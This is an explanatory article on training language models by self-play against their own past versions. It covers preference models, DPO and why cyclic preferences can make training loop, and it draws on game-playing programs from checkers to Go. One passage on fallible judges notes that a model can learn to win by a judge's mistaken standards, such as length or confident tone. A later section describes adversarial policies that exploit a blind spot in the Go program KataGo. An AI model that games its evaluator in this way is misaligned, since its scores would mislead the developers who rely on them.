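# Training language models by self-play against their own past versions, and the risk of cycling

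## What does it mean for a language model to train against its own past versions?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In a second phase, called post-training, developers adjust it to give useful and correct answers. One family of post-training methods, taken from game-playing programs, is self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The model's answers compete with other answers from the same model or an earlier copy. A judge picks the winners, and training makes answers like them more likely. Self-play is appealing partly because good human-written training data is costly and, as Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, increasingly scarce, whereas a model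 can generate fresh opponents for as long as someone pays for the computing. The risk is that, if the judge's preferences do not fit a single ranking, a model can keep beating its last version without getting any better.

### One round on one prompt

Researchers treat a language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. For example, if the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" had only three possible answers, the current policy, π_t, might give a probability of 0.5 to A (short and correct), 0.3 to B (long and correct) and 0.2 to C (vague). A real model builds an answer piece by piece and multiplies the probabilities of the pieces, so there are enormously many possible answers, but the same definitions apply.

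The trainer saves a copy of the current model, π_t, as a checkpoint, and draws several answers from the current model or from an older checkpoint. A judge, which may be a person, another model or a fixed rule, then compares the answers. Its preference function P(y beats y') gives the probability that it prefers answer y to answer y'. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret this number as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. The trainer then updates the model to make winning answers more likely. For example, if A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and A beats C four times in five, the update makes A more likely. The next round starts from the updated model, π_{t+1}.

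Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran such rounds on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer out of five three times. The researchers averaged the grades and paired the best answer with the worst for training. They trained a second model on 3,964 such pairs, and a third on 6,942 pairs produced by the second. With GPT-4 as outside judge on 256 test prompts, the second model beat the first in 55.5% of comparisons and lost in 11.7%, with the rest ties. The third beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. Against an older opponent, a model trained only on human-written examples, the second model won by 49.2% to 14.5% and the third by 62.5% to 9.8%. Progress against the latest opponent therefore came with progress against an older one, though over only two rounds of preference training.

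Drawing the answers from the model being trained is called on-policy sampling. The term is used a little loosely in practice, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) extends it to answers from a recent checkpoint. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how recent the answers need to be by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and refreshing the copy that wrote the answers at different intervals. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to everyday requests, the starting model had a win rate of 27.3%. Training only on the starting model's answers raised this to 53.2%. Refreshing the copy every ten steps gave 81.6%, and refreshing it every step gave 83.1%. Slightly stale answers were nearly as good as fresh ones, but answers that never changed were much worse. Results like these give developers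 a practical reason to train a model on its own recent output.

### How far a round moves the model

An update that simply chased wins could wreck the model. Trainers therefore choose a reference policy, often the model as it stood before preference training, and charge a cost for moving away from it. The usual cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

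which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The trainer maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a large β means a cautious update. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is accurate only near the kind of answers it was fitted on, and without the penalty the model can lose its variety and collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

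For a single prompt one can write the outcome of a round exactly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, do so for a method called identity preference optimisation, in which the reward of an answer is w(y), its average chance of beating an answer drawn from the opponent:

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(η · w(y)).

The step size η is the inverse of β. In the sky example, with π_t as both opponent and reference, A has an average win rate of 0.61, B of 0.45 and C of 0.30. A step size of 1 raises A's probability only from 0.50 to 0.55, and the new policy's divergence from π_t is 0.007. A step size of 5 gives A a probability of 0.74, B 0.20 and C 0.06, with a divergence of 0.13. This policy beats π_t in about 56% of comparisons.

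The reference model can stay fixed or change during training. If the trainer replaces it with the latest model after every round, the penalty limits how far the model can move in each round but not in total. Chen and colleagues describe updating the reference and using model-generated comparisons as increasingly common, and point out that together these practices create a loop in which the effects of small design choices can compound.

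Two notions from game theory describe where such a loop might lead. A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent. Against π_t above, it is to answer A every time, which wins 61% of comparisons. A Nash equilibrium, in this kind of game, is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. Munos and colleagues write it as the policy whose worst-case win rate is highest:

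π* = argmax_π min_π' P(π beats π'),

where P(π beats π') is the average of the preference function over answers drawn from the two policies. Always answering A is an equilibrium too in the sky example, because A beats everything else. When one answer beats all the others, finding the equilibrium just means finding that answer.

### Why one score per answer rules out loops

Most preference training does not work with the full preference function. It assumes that each answer has a single score, or reward, r(y), and that

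P(y beats y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that is closely related to the Elo ratings used in chess. Equal scores give each side a one-half probability of winning, and the higher scorer becomes more likely to win as the gap grows. The sky example fits the model with scores of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C.

Under this formula, A beats B more than half the time exactly when r(A) is greater than r(B). A loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Preferences that contain such a loop are called cyclic, and those that fit a single ranking from best to worst are called transitive. Bradley-Terry scores can express only transitive preferences, and not all of those, because the win rates of A against B and B against C determine the win rate of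 A against C.

A population's preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's do. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three answers, X, Y and Z, and three equally large groups of people. The first group prefers X to Y, the second Y to Z and the third Z to X, and each is indifferent about every other pair. Across the whole population, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two times in three. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. If the first group shrinks slightly, Y gets the highest score, and a policy that maximises the score will always answer Y, although X still beats Y in nearly two comparisons out of three. The Nash equilibrium still gives each answer a probability close to one third.

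Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this limit in trained models in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. They fitted reward models to deliberately cyclic comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. Their alternative, which represents each answer with several numbers instead of one, was almost perfectly accurate. A judge that reads two answers side by side can also express cycles, but comparing every pair among K answers takes on the order of K² evaluations. Scoring each answer separately takes only K, which is one reason scores remain popular.

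### Direct preference optimisation

The older recipe for learning from comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Trainers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to raise the model's reward under the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to merge the two. For any reward, the best policy under the penalty is π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, this equation gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(y) equals β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so that shared term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

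L = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

Trainers adjust the model to reduce the average of this loss over all pairs. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference policy. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order count for more. At the start, the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, then with β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the loss falls to 0.63.

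Developers still use DPO. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) lists it as the stage after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). DPO can run once on a fixed set of comparisons, which is not self-play. It becomes self-play when the trainer draws new answers from the latest model, collects new verdicts and runs DPO again. Either way, DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so no DPO solution can fully satisfy majority preferences that form a loop.

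### Who decides the winner

Self-play for language models covers quite different arrangements, and the chance of a loop depends heavily on what settles each contest.

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) have the previous model answer prompts from an existing dataset, then train the new model to favour the dataset's answers over the old model's. Their loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous model as the reference. The method treats the dataset's answers as human-written, although the dialogues in this experiment came from OpenAI's models. Asked how commuters in Southampton mostly travel, the starting model gave precise percentages that it had probably made up. The dataset's answer named buses, with a caveat about the lack of current data, and after one round of training the model also gave a hedged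 answer without figures. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training stops only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. Because every version is trained towards the same fixed target, there is little risk of cycling, but the dataset limits how much the model can improve.

In another kind of self-play, a judge compares two answers that the model wrote, and the judge's preferences may form a loop. If the judge grades each answer separately, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the grades within a round form a ranking. But their judge was the model being trained, so the ranking could change between rounds. Judges also make mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead the judge. Average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse, and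 rose to between 0.64 and 0.84 when the judges had an explicit list of criteria. A model that trains against such a judge learns to win by the judge's standards, even where those are mistaken.

Elsewhere, a checker or the rules of a game decide the result. For mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues used a program that compares the final answer with a known solution. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes two systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which the model also invents the problems and automatic verification judges the answers. Most current work relies on verification, and Yu and colleagues found in their survey that studies are concentrated in domains such as code and mathematics, where it is possible. A checker that marks answers right or wrong gives each answer one of two scores, so it cannot produce a loop among answers. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) let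 one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, with a reward of +1, 0 or −1 at the end. The rules determine the result of every match, but games can still produce loops, because in some of them strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Rock, paper, scissors is the standard example of cycling. Suppose a judge's preferences among three styles of answer follow that pattern, and the first model always answers in the "rock" style. If each new model is trained to beat the one before it, the second learns "paper", the third learns "scissors", and the fourth learns "rock". Each version wins every comparison with its predecessor, but the fourth is the same as the first. Real updates are gentler, but Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that repeated preference training can oscillate indefinitely when preferences are cyclic and the updates are too aggressive.

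## What did self-play achieve in games, and where did it fall short?

Designers of self-play programs must choose which copy of itself a program plays against. Over about sixty years, they have tried a frozen copy, an identical copy, the best copy so far, the latest copy and a sample of old copies. The choice affected how strong the programs became and what kinds of weaknesses they kept.

### A learning copy against a fixed copy

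In the 1950s Arthur Samuel programmed an IBM computer to learn checkers. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach with a weighted sum of 16 features, such as control of the centre, plus a fixed term for the number of pieces. It learned by changing the weights and swapping weak features for others from a reserve list. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reports that he first had the program learn while it played both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game to give Alpha a stable standard. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a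 deliberately crude change meant to get it out of a dead end.

Learning was still unsteady. Over the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so that what had counted in a position's favor now counted against it, or vice versa. Samuel made several repairs, including letting Beta adopt Alpha's weights only after Alpha had won a majority of games, because a single win could be luck. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had kept Beta from adopting Alpha's weights during some of the second. He also expected trouble once Beta was good, because Alpha might swing back and forth around Beta's settings several times before finding any that beat them.

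### One network on both sides

Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing both sides. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimated the expected outcome of every position the dice allowed and picked the best one for the side to move. After each move, the training procedure shifted the network's earlier estimates towards its newest one, and at the end of the game, towards the actual result. The network started with random weights, so both sides played randomly at first, and games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 when people play.

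After 200,000 games of self-play, a network that received only the raw board position played backgammon about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from records of expert games. Adding hand-designed features made it much stronger. In 1991 the first full version lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. A later version lost 7 points over 38 games, and the next lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls after seeing the program's analysis.

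Tesauro attributed much of TD-Gammon's success to the dice in backgammon. Dice rolls push both copies of the network into positions that neither would have chosen, so it trains on a wide range of play. He warned that in a game without chance, a program that trains against itself may encounter only a narrow set of positions and develop a terrible strategy that looks sound because its only opponent plays the same way. He noted that researchers had already found such failures in checkers and Go, and suggested adding randomness to these games.

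### The best version so far, or simply the latest

Go has no dice. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned the game from its rules alone, and Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how. For any position, a neural network gives a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The search uses the network's outputs as a guide and returns a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

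(z − v)² − Σ π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term improves the prediction of the winner, and the second moves the network's choices closer to those of the search. The last term discourages very large weights. The program chose its first 30 moves partly at random and added noise to the search, to supply the variety that dice give backgammon.

Training saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and each checkpoint played 400 games against the best version so far. If it won more than 55%, it replaced that version and generated the next batches of 25,000 self-play games. The 55% threshold was meant to keep out lucky winners, since a checkpoint that was only equally strong would pass about one time in fifty. The test filtered out weak checkpoints, but it could not detect a cycle because it compared each checkpoint only with the current best. In rock, paper, scissors, a player that switched from rock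 to paper to scissors and back to rock would pass every time, because each choice beats the one before it.

In Go, Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly through self-play, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier work had led people to expect. After three days of training and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. The match used the same two-hour time limits as the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48. A version with a larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

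DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, dropped the test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it kept a single network, updated it continually, and always generated games with the latest weights. The same method learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In 100-game matches at one minute per move, AlphaZero lost no games to the chess program Stockfish and eight to the shogi program Elmo, and it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

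*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), the full account of AlphaZero, used slower games, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish and Elmo each ran on 44 processor cores, and AlphaZero ran on one machine with four specialised chips. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Separate training runs reached similar strength. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong.

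Playing only the latest version therefore did no visible harm in these three games. But the 61% result does not isolate the effect of dropping the test, because AlphaZero also lacked some Go-specific aids, such as training on rotated and reflected copies of each position.

### What board games supply

Self-play benefited from several features of these games that language tasks may lack. The most obvious is a fixed rule for winning. A finished game of Go has one correct result, which takes very little computation to determine and does not depend on anyone's taste. Judges of language-model answers can be mistaken or have cyclic preferences, though mathematics problems with checkable answers are closer to Go.

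Search matters at least as much. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 when it chose moves without search and 5,185 with search. The network was trained to imitate its own play with search, so it was learning from a far stronger player. In the simplest preference training for language models, the winning answer is the best of a few that the model wrote, so the model learns from answers only slightly better than its usual ones.

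Skill in Go also comes close to a single ranking, at least among programs of this family. Elo ratings give each player one score, as the Bradley-Terry model does for answers. AlphaGo Zero rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master's 4,858, which predicts that it should win about 87% of their games. It won 89 games in a separate 100-game match. One pair of programs cannot rule out loops elsewhere, but such predictions would often fail in a strongly cyclic game.

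Even in Go, ratings based on self-play exaggerated a program's progress against other opponents. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals when they fitted the rating scale, because without them the program's ratings were unrealistically high.

Finally, programs can play many games quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, while the two rounds of the Llama 2 experiment described earlier used fewer than 11,000 pairs of answers. According to DeepMind (2017), each iteration improves the program a little, which raises the quality of the next games. Over millions of games, these small gains can accumulate, and chance has less effect on what the program learns.

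### When the latest version was not enough

Outside board games, training against only the opponent's latest version often worked poorly. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated four-legged "ants" and two-legged humanoids to compete in a three-dimensional world with realistic physics. They wrestled in a ring, raced past each other to a goal, blocked an opponent's path and took penalty kicks. When two ants racing for their goals trained only against each other's latest version, one gained an early advantage and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen old versions kept the contest balanced.

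The researchers then compared different ranges of opponents in the wrestling task. The trainer draws an opponent at random from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the opponent's latest version. Setting δ to 1 means playing only the latest version, and 0 means drawing from the whole history. The researchers had four learners, each trained with a different δ, play one another. They averaged the results over 30 points in training, with 800 games for each pairing at each point. Games not shown here as wins or losses were draws.

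| Opponents in training | Humanoid won | Humanoid lost | Ant won | Ant lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both the ant and the humanoid. The ant did best against opponents drawn from its whole training history. The humanoid did best by a wide margin against opponents from the most recent half, and using its whole history was not much better than using only the latest version. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant flailing in a small ring is still a useful opponent, while an untrained humanoid falls over and offers little to learn from.

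In long runs, the agents also behaved in a way that was closer to cycling. They became specialists against their particular opponent, and their win rates oscillated as each side adapted to the other. These specialists did badly against opponents from other training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Training three policies together, each facing current and past versions of all three, produced clearly better humanoid wrestlers than training one policy alone. It made little difference for ants, perhaps because separate runs tended to produce similar ants.

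The OpenAI Five system played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters fight to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) had the current policy play itself in 80% of training games and past versions in the other 20%. They did this to avoid what they call strategy collapse, in which an agent may need only a few tactics to beat its immediate predecessor and so forget how to handle other opponents.

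They did not draw the past versions evenly. Each one had a score q_i, and the trainer chose version i with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). A new version joined the pool every ten iterations, with a score equal to the highest already there. Whenever the current policy beat version i, that version's score fell:

q_i ← q_i − 0.01 / (N · p_i),

where N is the number of past versions. If the old version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by p_i corrects for the fact that some versions play more often, so on average a score falls in proportion to how often the current policy beats that version. Opponents that still cause trouble come up more and more, and those that have become easy fade out. Early on, when the agent was improving fast, old versions soon dropped away. Later, as progress slowed, the agent faced a much wider range of its past.

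After ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019, in a version of the game limited to 17 of its 117 characters. Days later it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. In nearly half of those wins the opponents gave up before the end, but without those games the figure is still about 99%. The result shows that self-play with some past opponents can work at this scale, but not how much the past opponents contributed. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details without testing each one separately because of the cost of each run.

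OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch in two months, using the final version of the system, and it won over 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five. The public had won only 42 games against OpenAI Five, yet a much better player was possible. DeepMind's AlphaStar, built at about the same time for StarCraft II, varied the opponents more, using a league of agents that trained to beat chosen subsets of one another.

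### A superhuman program with a blind spot

The agent that beat OpenAI Five was better at Dota 2, but an opponent can also win without being better in general. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and plays well above the human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat fixed copies of KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and it could still beat KataGo even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

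In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attack depends on leading KataGo to build a group that closes into a ring, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. Researchers call this a cyclic attack because of the group's shape, and the name is unrelated to cyclic preferences. The Go expert among the researchers learned the method and, without a computer's help, won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

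KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence. The researchers further trained an existing adversary against a defended version of KataGo from December 2023. It learned a variation of the old attack and won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from this new attack too, and the researchers trained another adversary. It used another variation, with larger and more oblong rings, and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The lower win rates suggest that the defence made attacks harder to carry out, though differences in search make the figures hard to compare exactly.

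Exploitability measures this weakness as the amount by which the best possible opponent's win rate exceeds one half. A 97% win rate means that the original KataGo's exploitability, at the settings tested, was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. For the May 2024 version, the corresponding figure is at least 0.06. Both are lower bounds because a better attacker may exist. Self-play measures how the program does against opponents that play much as it does. If no version tries to trap a ring, the program doesn't learn to defend one, and its win rate against past versions can rise for years without revealing this weakness. Tesauro had described much the same danger in 1995.

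People can easily handle the ring positions correctly, so a person who would lose badly to KataGo can avoid a trap that defeats it. Once a specialist attacker is included, Go programs can no longer be ranked in a single order of strength.

This is a different failure from cycling. A program can beat every earlier version of itself, never cycle, and still be highly exploitable because all its versions share a blind spot. Training against old checkpoints would not help, since none of them plays the attack that exploits it. Fixing the blind spot requires an opponent that searches for it, and KataGo's record suggests that one round of searching is not enough. A program that cycles does meet the strategies that beat it, but as it learns to counter each one, it loses its defence against the others. Old checkpoints can help in that case because they still play strategies that the latest version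 can no longer counter.

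## Why can a player keep beating its last version without getting better?

In the earlier example of rock, paper, scissors, each new version plays the best response to the last. Version 1 plays rock, version 2 paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, but version 4 loses every game to version 2. Exploitability stays at its maximum of 0.5.

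Comparing each version only with the last one can make this look like rapid progress. Suppose chance plays a part, so that the favoured style wins only two games in three. That corresponds to a lead of 120 points on the Elo scale. After thirty rounds, a developer who added up these leads would conclude that the program had gained about 3,600 points, although version 31 plays exactly like version 1.

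### Splitting a game into a ranking and a loop

Most games are neither a pure ranking nor a pure loop. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any symmetric zero-sum game, one in which both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, is the sum of the two. Let φ(v, w) be the margin by which player v beats player w, for example P(v beats w) − 1/2. The theorem splits it as

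φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w).

The rating f(v) is v's average margin over all possible opponents. The transitive part of the margin between two players is the difference in their ratings, and the cyclic part, c, is the rest. For every player, c averages to zero across opponents, so gains against some opponents balance losses against others.

For example, suppose paper beats rock in 80% of games, scissors beats paper in 70%, and rock beats scissors in 60%. Subtracting 50% from each gives margins of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Paper and scissors have equal ratings, and rock's is 0.1 lower. The rest is a loop in which each style beats one other style by 0.2. Paper's margin over rock is therefore 0.1 from the ratings plus 0.2 from the loop, while rock's margin over scissors is 0.2 from the loop minus 0.1 from the ratings.

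A cyclic part makes training cycle only if it is strong enough to outweigh the differences in rating. If rock's rating were 0.25 below the others instead of 0.1, rock would win only 45% of its games against scissors. Scissors would then beat both other styles, and a program trained on best responses would reach scissors and stay there.

The size of the cyclic part also depends on how one measures margins and which opponents one averages over. The preferences in the earlier sky example fit a Bradley-Terry ranking perfectly, but measuring margins as P − 1/2 leaves a small cyclic remainder of 0.011. If φ is the log-odds instead, the remainder is zero. A single figure for a game's cyclicity therefore means little unless these choices are reported with it.

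Self-play relies on the transitive part. If φ(v, w) is just f(v) − f(w), a version that beats its predecessor must have a higher rating, so it also beats every version before that. Training against a copy is a good idea in such games because the copy is always about as strong as the learner. A much weaker opponent would lose almost regardless of what the learner did, so the learner would learn little. But as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, the method assumes that a local improvement is a global one, and nothing in the training procedure checks this. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better, and would discover the loop only when scissors appeared.

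Their disc game is a smooth version of rock, paper, scissors. A player is a point in a disc, with coordinates (v₁, v₂), and its margin over another player is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

The payoff to v against w is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v to w. A player away from the centre therefore beats any other such player less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any less than half a turn clockwise. Three players evenly spaced on a circle around the centre reproduce rock, paper, scissors. A player at the centre draws with everyone, and this is the equilibrium.

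A player that trains against its own copy in this game never approaches the centre. The direction that gains most against the copy is (v₂, −v₁), at right angles to the line from the centre. A step of η times this direction beats the old version by η·r², where r is the old distance from the centre, but it also increases the squared distance from r² to r²(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, a full lap takes 63 steps and leaves the player 37% further out, although each version beats the one before.

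### Why small steps do not remove the loop

Training a language model shifts probabilities gradually, so one might expect it to drift into the equilibrium instead of jumping from rock to paper. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the standard gradual rule, the multiplicative weights update, in a form that suits language models:

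π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · w_t(y)), where w_t(y) = P(y beats π_t).

This is the one-round update from the sky example, with the latest model as both opponent and reference. Suppose the first policy in ordinary rock, paper, scissors plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. If a draw counts as half a win, rock wins 50% of the time against this policy, paper 62.5% and scissors 37.5%. A step size of 1 changes the policy to 49.8% rock, 28.2% paper and 22.0% scissors, and the new policy beats the old one 50.8% of the time. With this kind of update, the new policy always beats the previous one unless all the answers the previous policy uses win equally often against it, because the update moves probability towards answers with above-average win rates.

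To see where the updates lead, imagine making them so small and frequent that the policy changes continuously. Write r, p and s for the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Each one then grows or shrinks at a rate set by how far its win rate is above or below one half:

growth rate of r = (s − p)/2, growth rate of p = (r − s)/2, growth rate of s = (p − r)/2.

The three rates add up to zero, so the product r·p·s never changes. It is 1/32 for the starting policy above but 1/27 at the equilibrium, where each style has a probability of one third, so the policy cannot reach the equilibrium. It travels around a closed curve indefinitely. Along the curve, each style's share varies between 19% and 50%, and the policy's exploitability varies between about 0.07 and 0.14.

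Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that when two learners play a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every option, the pair returns arbitrarily close to almost every starting point, infinitely often. In their proof, a quantity that generalises the product above stays constant, which keeps the learners within a bounded region. The motion also preserves volume in a plot of the options' accumulated payoffs relative to one another, so a region of starting points can never shrink to a single end point. Replacing the KL-type penalty behind the multiplicative update with another penalty changes the shape of the orbits but does not stop them.

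If the equilibrium never uses some options, the learners gradually stop playing them and cycle among the rest. The learners settle only when the game has a single equilibrium that always uses the same option, as in the sky example.

Real training takes steps of finite size, and the orbit then turns into an outward spiral. In the update, the new probabilities must add up to one, so the trainer divides by Z = Σ π_t(y) · exp(η · w_t(y)). In rock, paper, scissors the three win rates always add up to 3/2, which gives

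log(r·p·s) after the step = log(r·p·s) before it − 3(log Z − η/2).

The policy's average win rate against itself is one half, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. So log Z is at least η/2, and the product falls at every step unless all three win rates are equal. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy rises by log Z − η/2. In the numerical example, a single update raises it from 0.057 to 0.061.

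Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. Near the equilibrium, with a step size of 1, each lap takes about 22 updates and multiplies the divergence by six. With a step size of 0.1, each lap takes about 218 updates and the divergence grows by only 20%. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that in any zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every option, players move away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. The result also holds when players use different step sizes and when step sizes shrink over time.

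Language-model trainers estimate win rates from a sample of answers, and there is little reason to expect the resulting noise to push a policy back towards the equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that when players learn from sampled moves and their strategies leave a closed region that lies away from the boundary, the expected time until they return is infinite. These results concern an update with no fixed anchor. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy adds an inward pull, which can overcome the spiral if it is strong enough relative to the step size.

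### Why the average can be sound while every version moves

Each version on the closed curve is exploitable, but the versions' weaknesses cancel out when averaged over a complete lap. The probability of rock returns to its starting value after a lap, so its growth rate, (s − p)/2, must average zero. Scissors and paper therefore have the same average probability. The same argument for paper shows that rock and scissors do too. Each move's probability therefore averages exactly one third, which is the equilibrium, although no single version reaches it.

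This is an instance of a rule that holds for any preference function. Let the average policy, π̄, pick one of the T versions at random and use its answer. Then

exploitability of π̄ = max_y P(y beats π̄) − 1/2

= max_y (1/T) Σ_t P(y beats π_t) − 1/2

= max_y (1/T) Σ_t [P(y beats π_t) − P(π_t beats π_t)].

The second line follows because π̄ is a random choice among the versions, and the third because a policy scores exactly one half against itself. The last line is the learner's average regret, which is how much more often it would have won against the same opponents had it given the single best answer in every round. If the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, so does the exploitability of its average policy, even if its individual versions never settle.

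The multiplicative update has low regret, and the proof again uses Z. Multiplying the updates for all T rounds together gives the final probability of an answer y. Since this cannot exceed one, and log Z is at most η/2 + η²/8 in each round,

(1/T) Σ_t w_t(y) − 1/2 ≤ η/8 + log(1/π₁(y)) / (ηT).

If the three styles start out equally likely and training runs for 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.1, the average policy's exploitability is at most 0.024. The latest policy, however, may by then have spiraled far outward. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time, average regret falls in proportion to 1/t even though the players cycle forever. A developer therefore cannot tell from a falling regret curve whether the model has settled.

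The guarantee is too weak to be useful after only two or three rounds of preference training. If the answer that best exploits the model starts with a probability of one in a million, it takes about 2,800 rounds, even with the best step size, before the formula guarantees that the answer's average advantage is no more than 0.05. Methods that draw fresh answers at every training step can reach thousands of rounds, but a neural network only approximates the exact update that the proof assumes.

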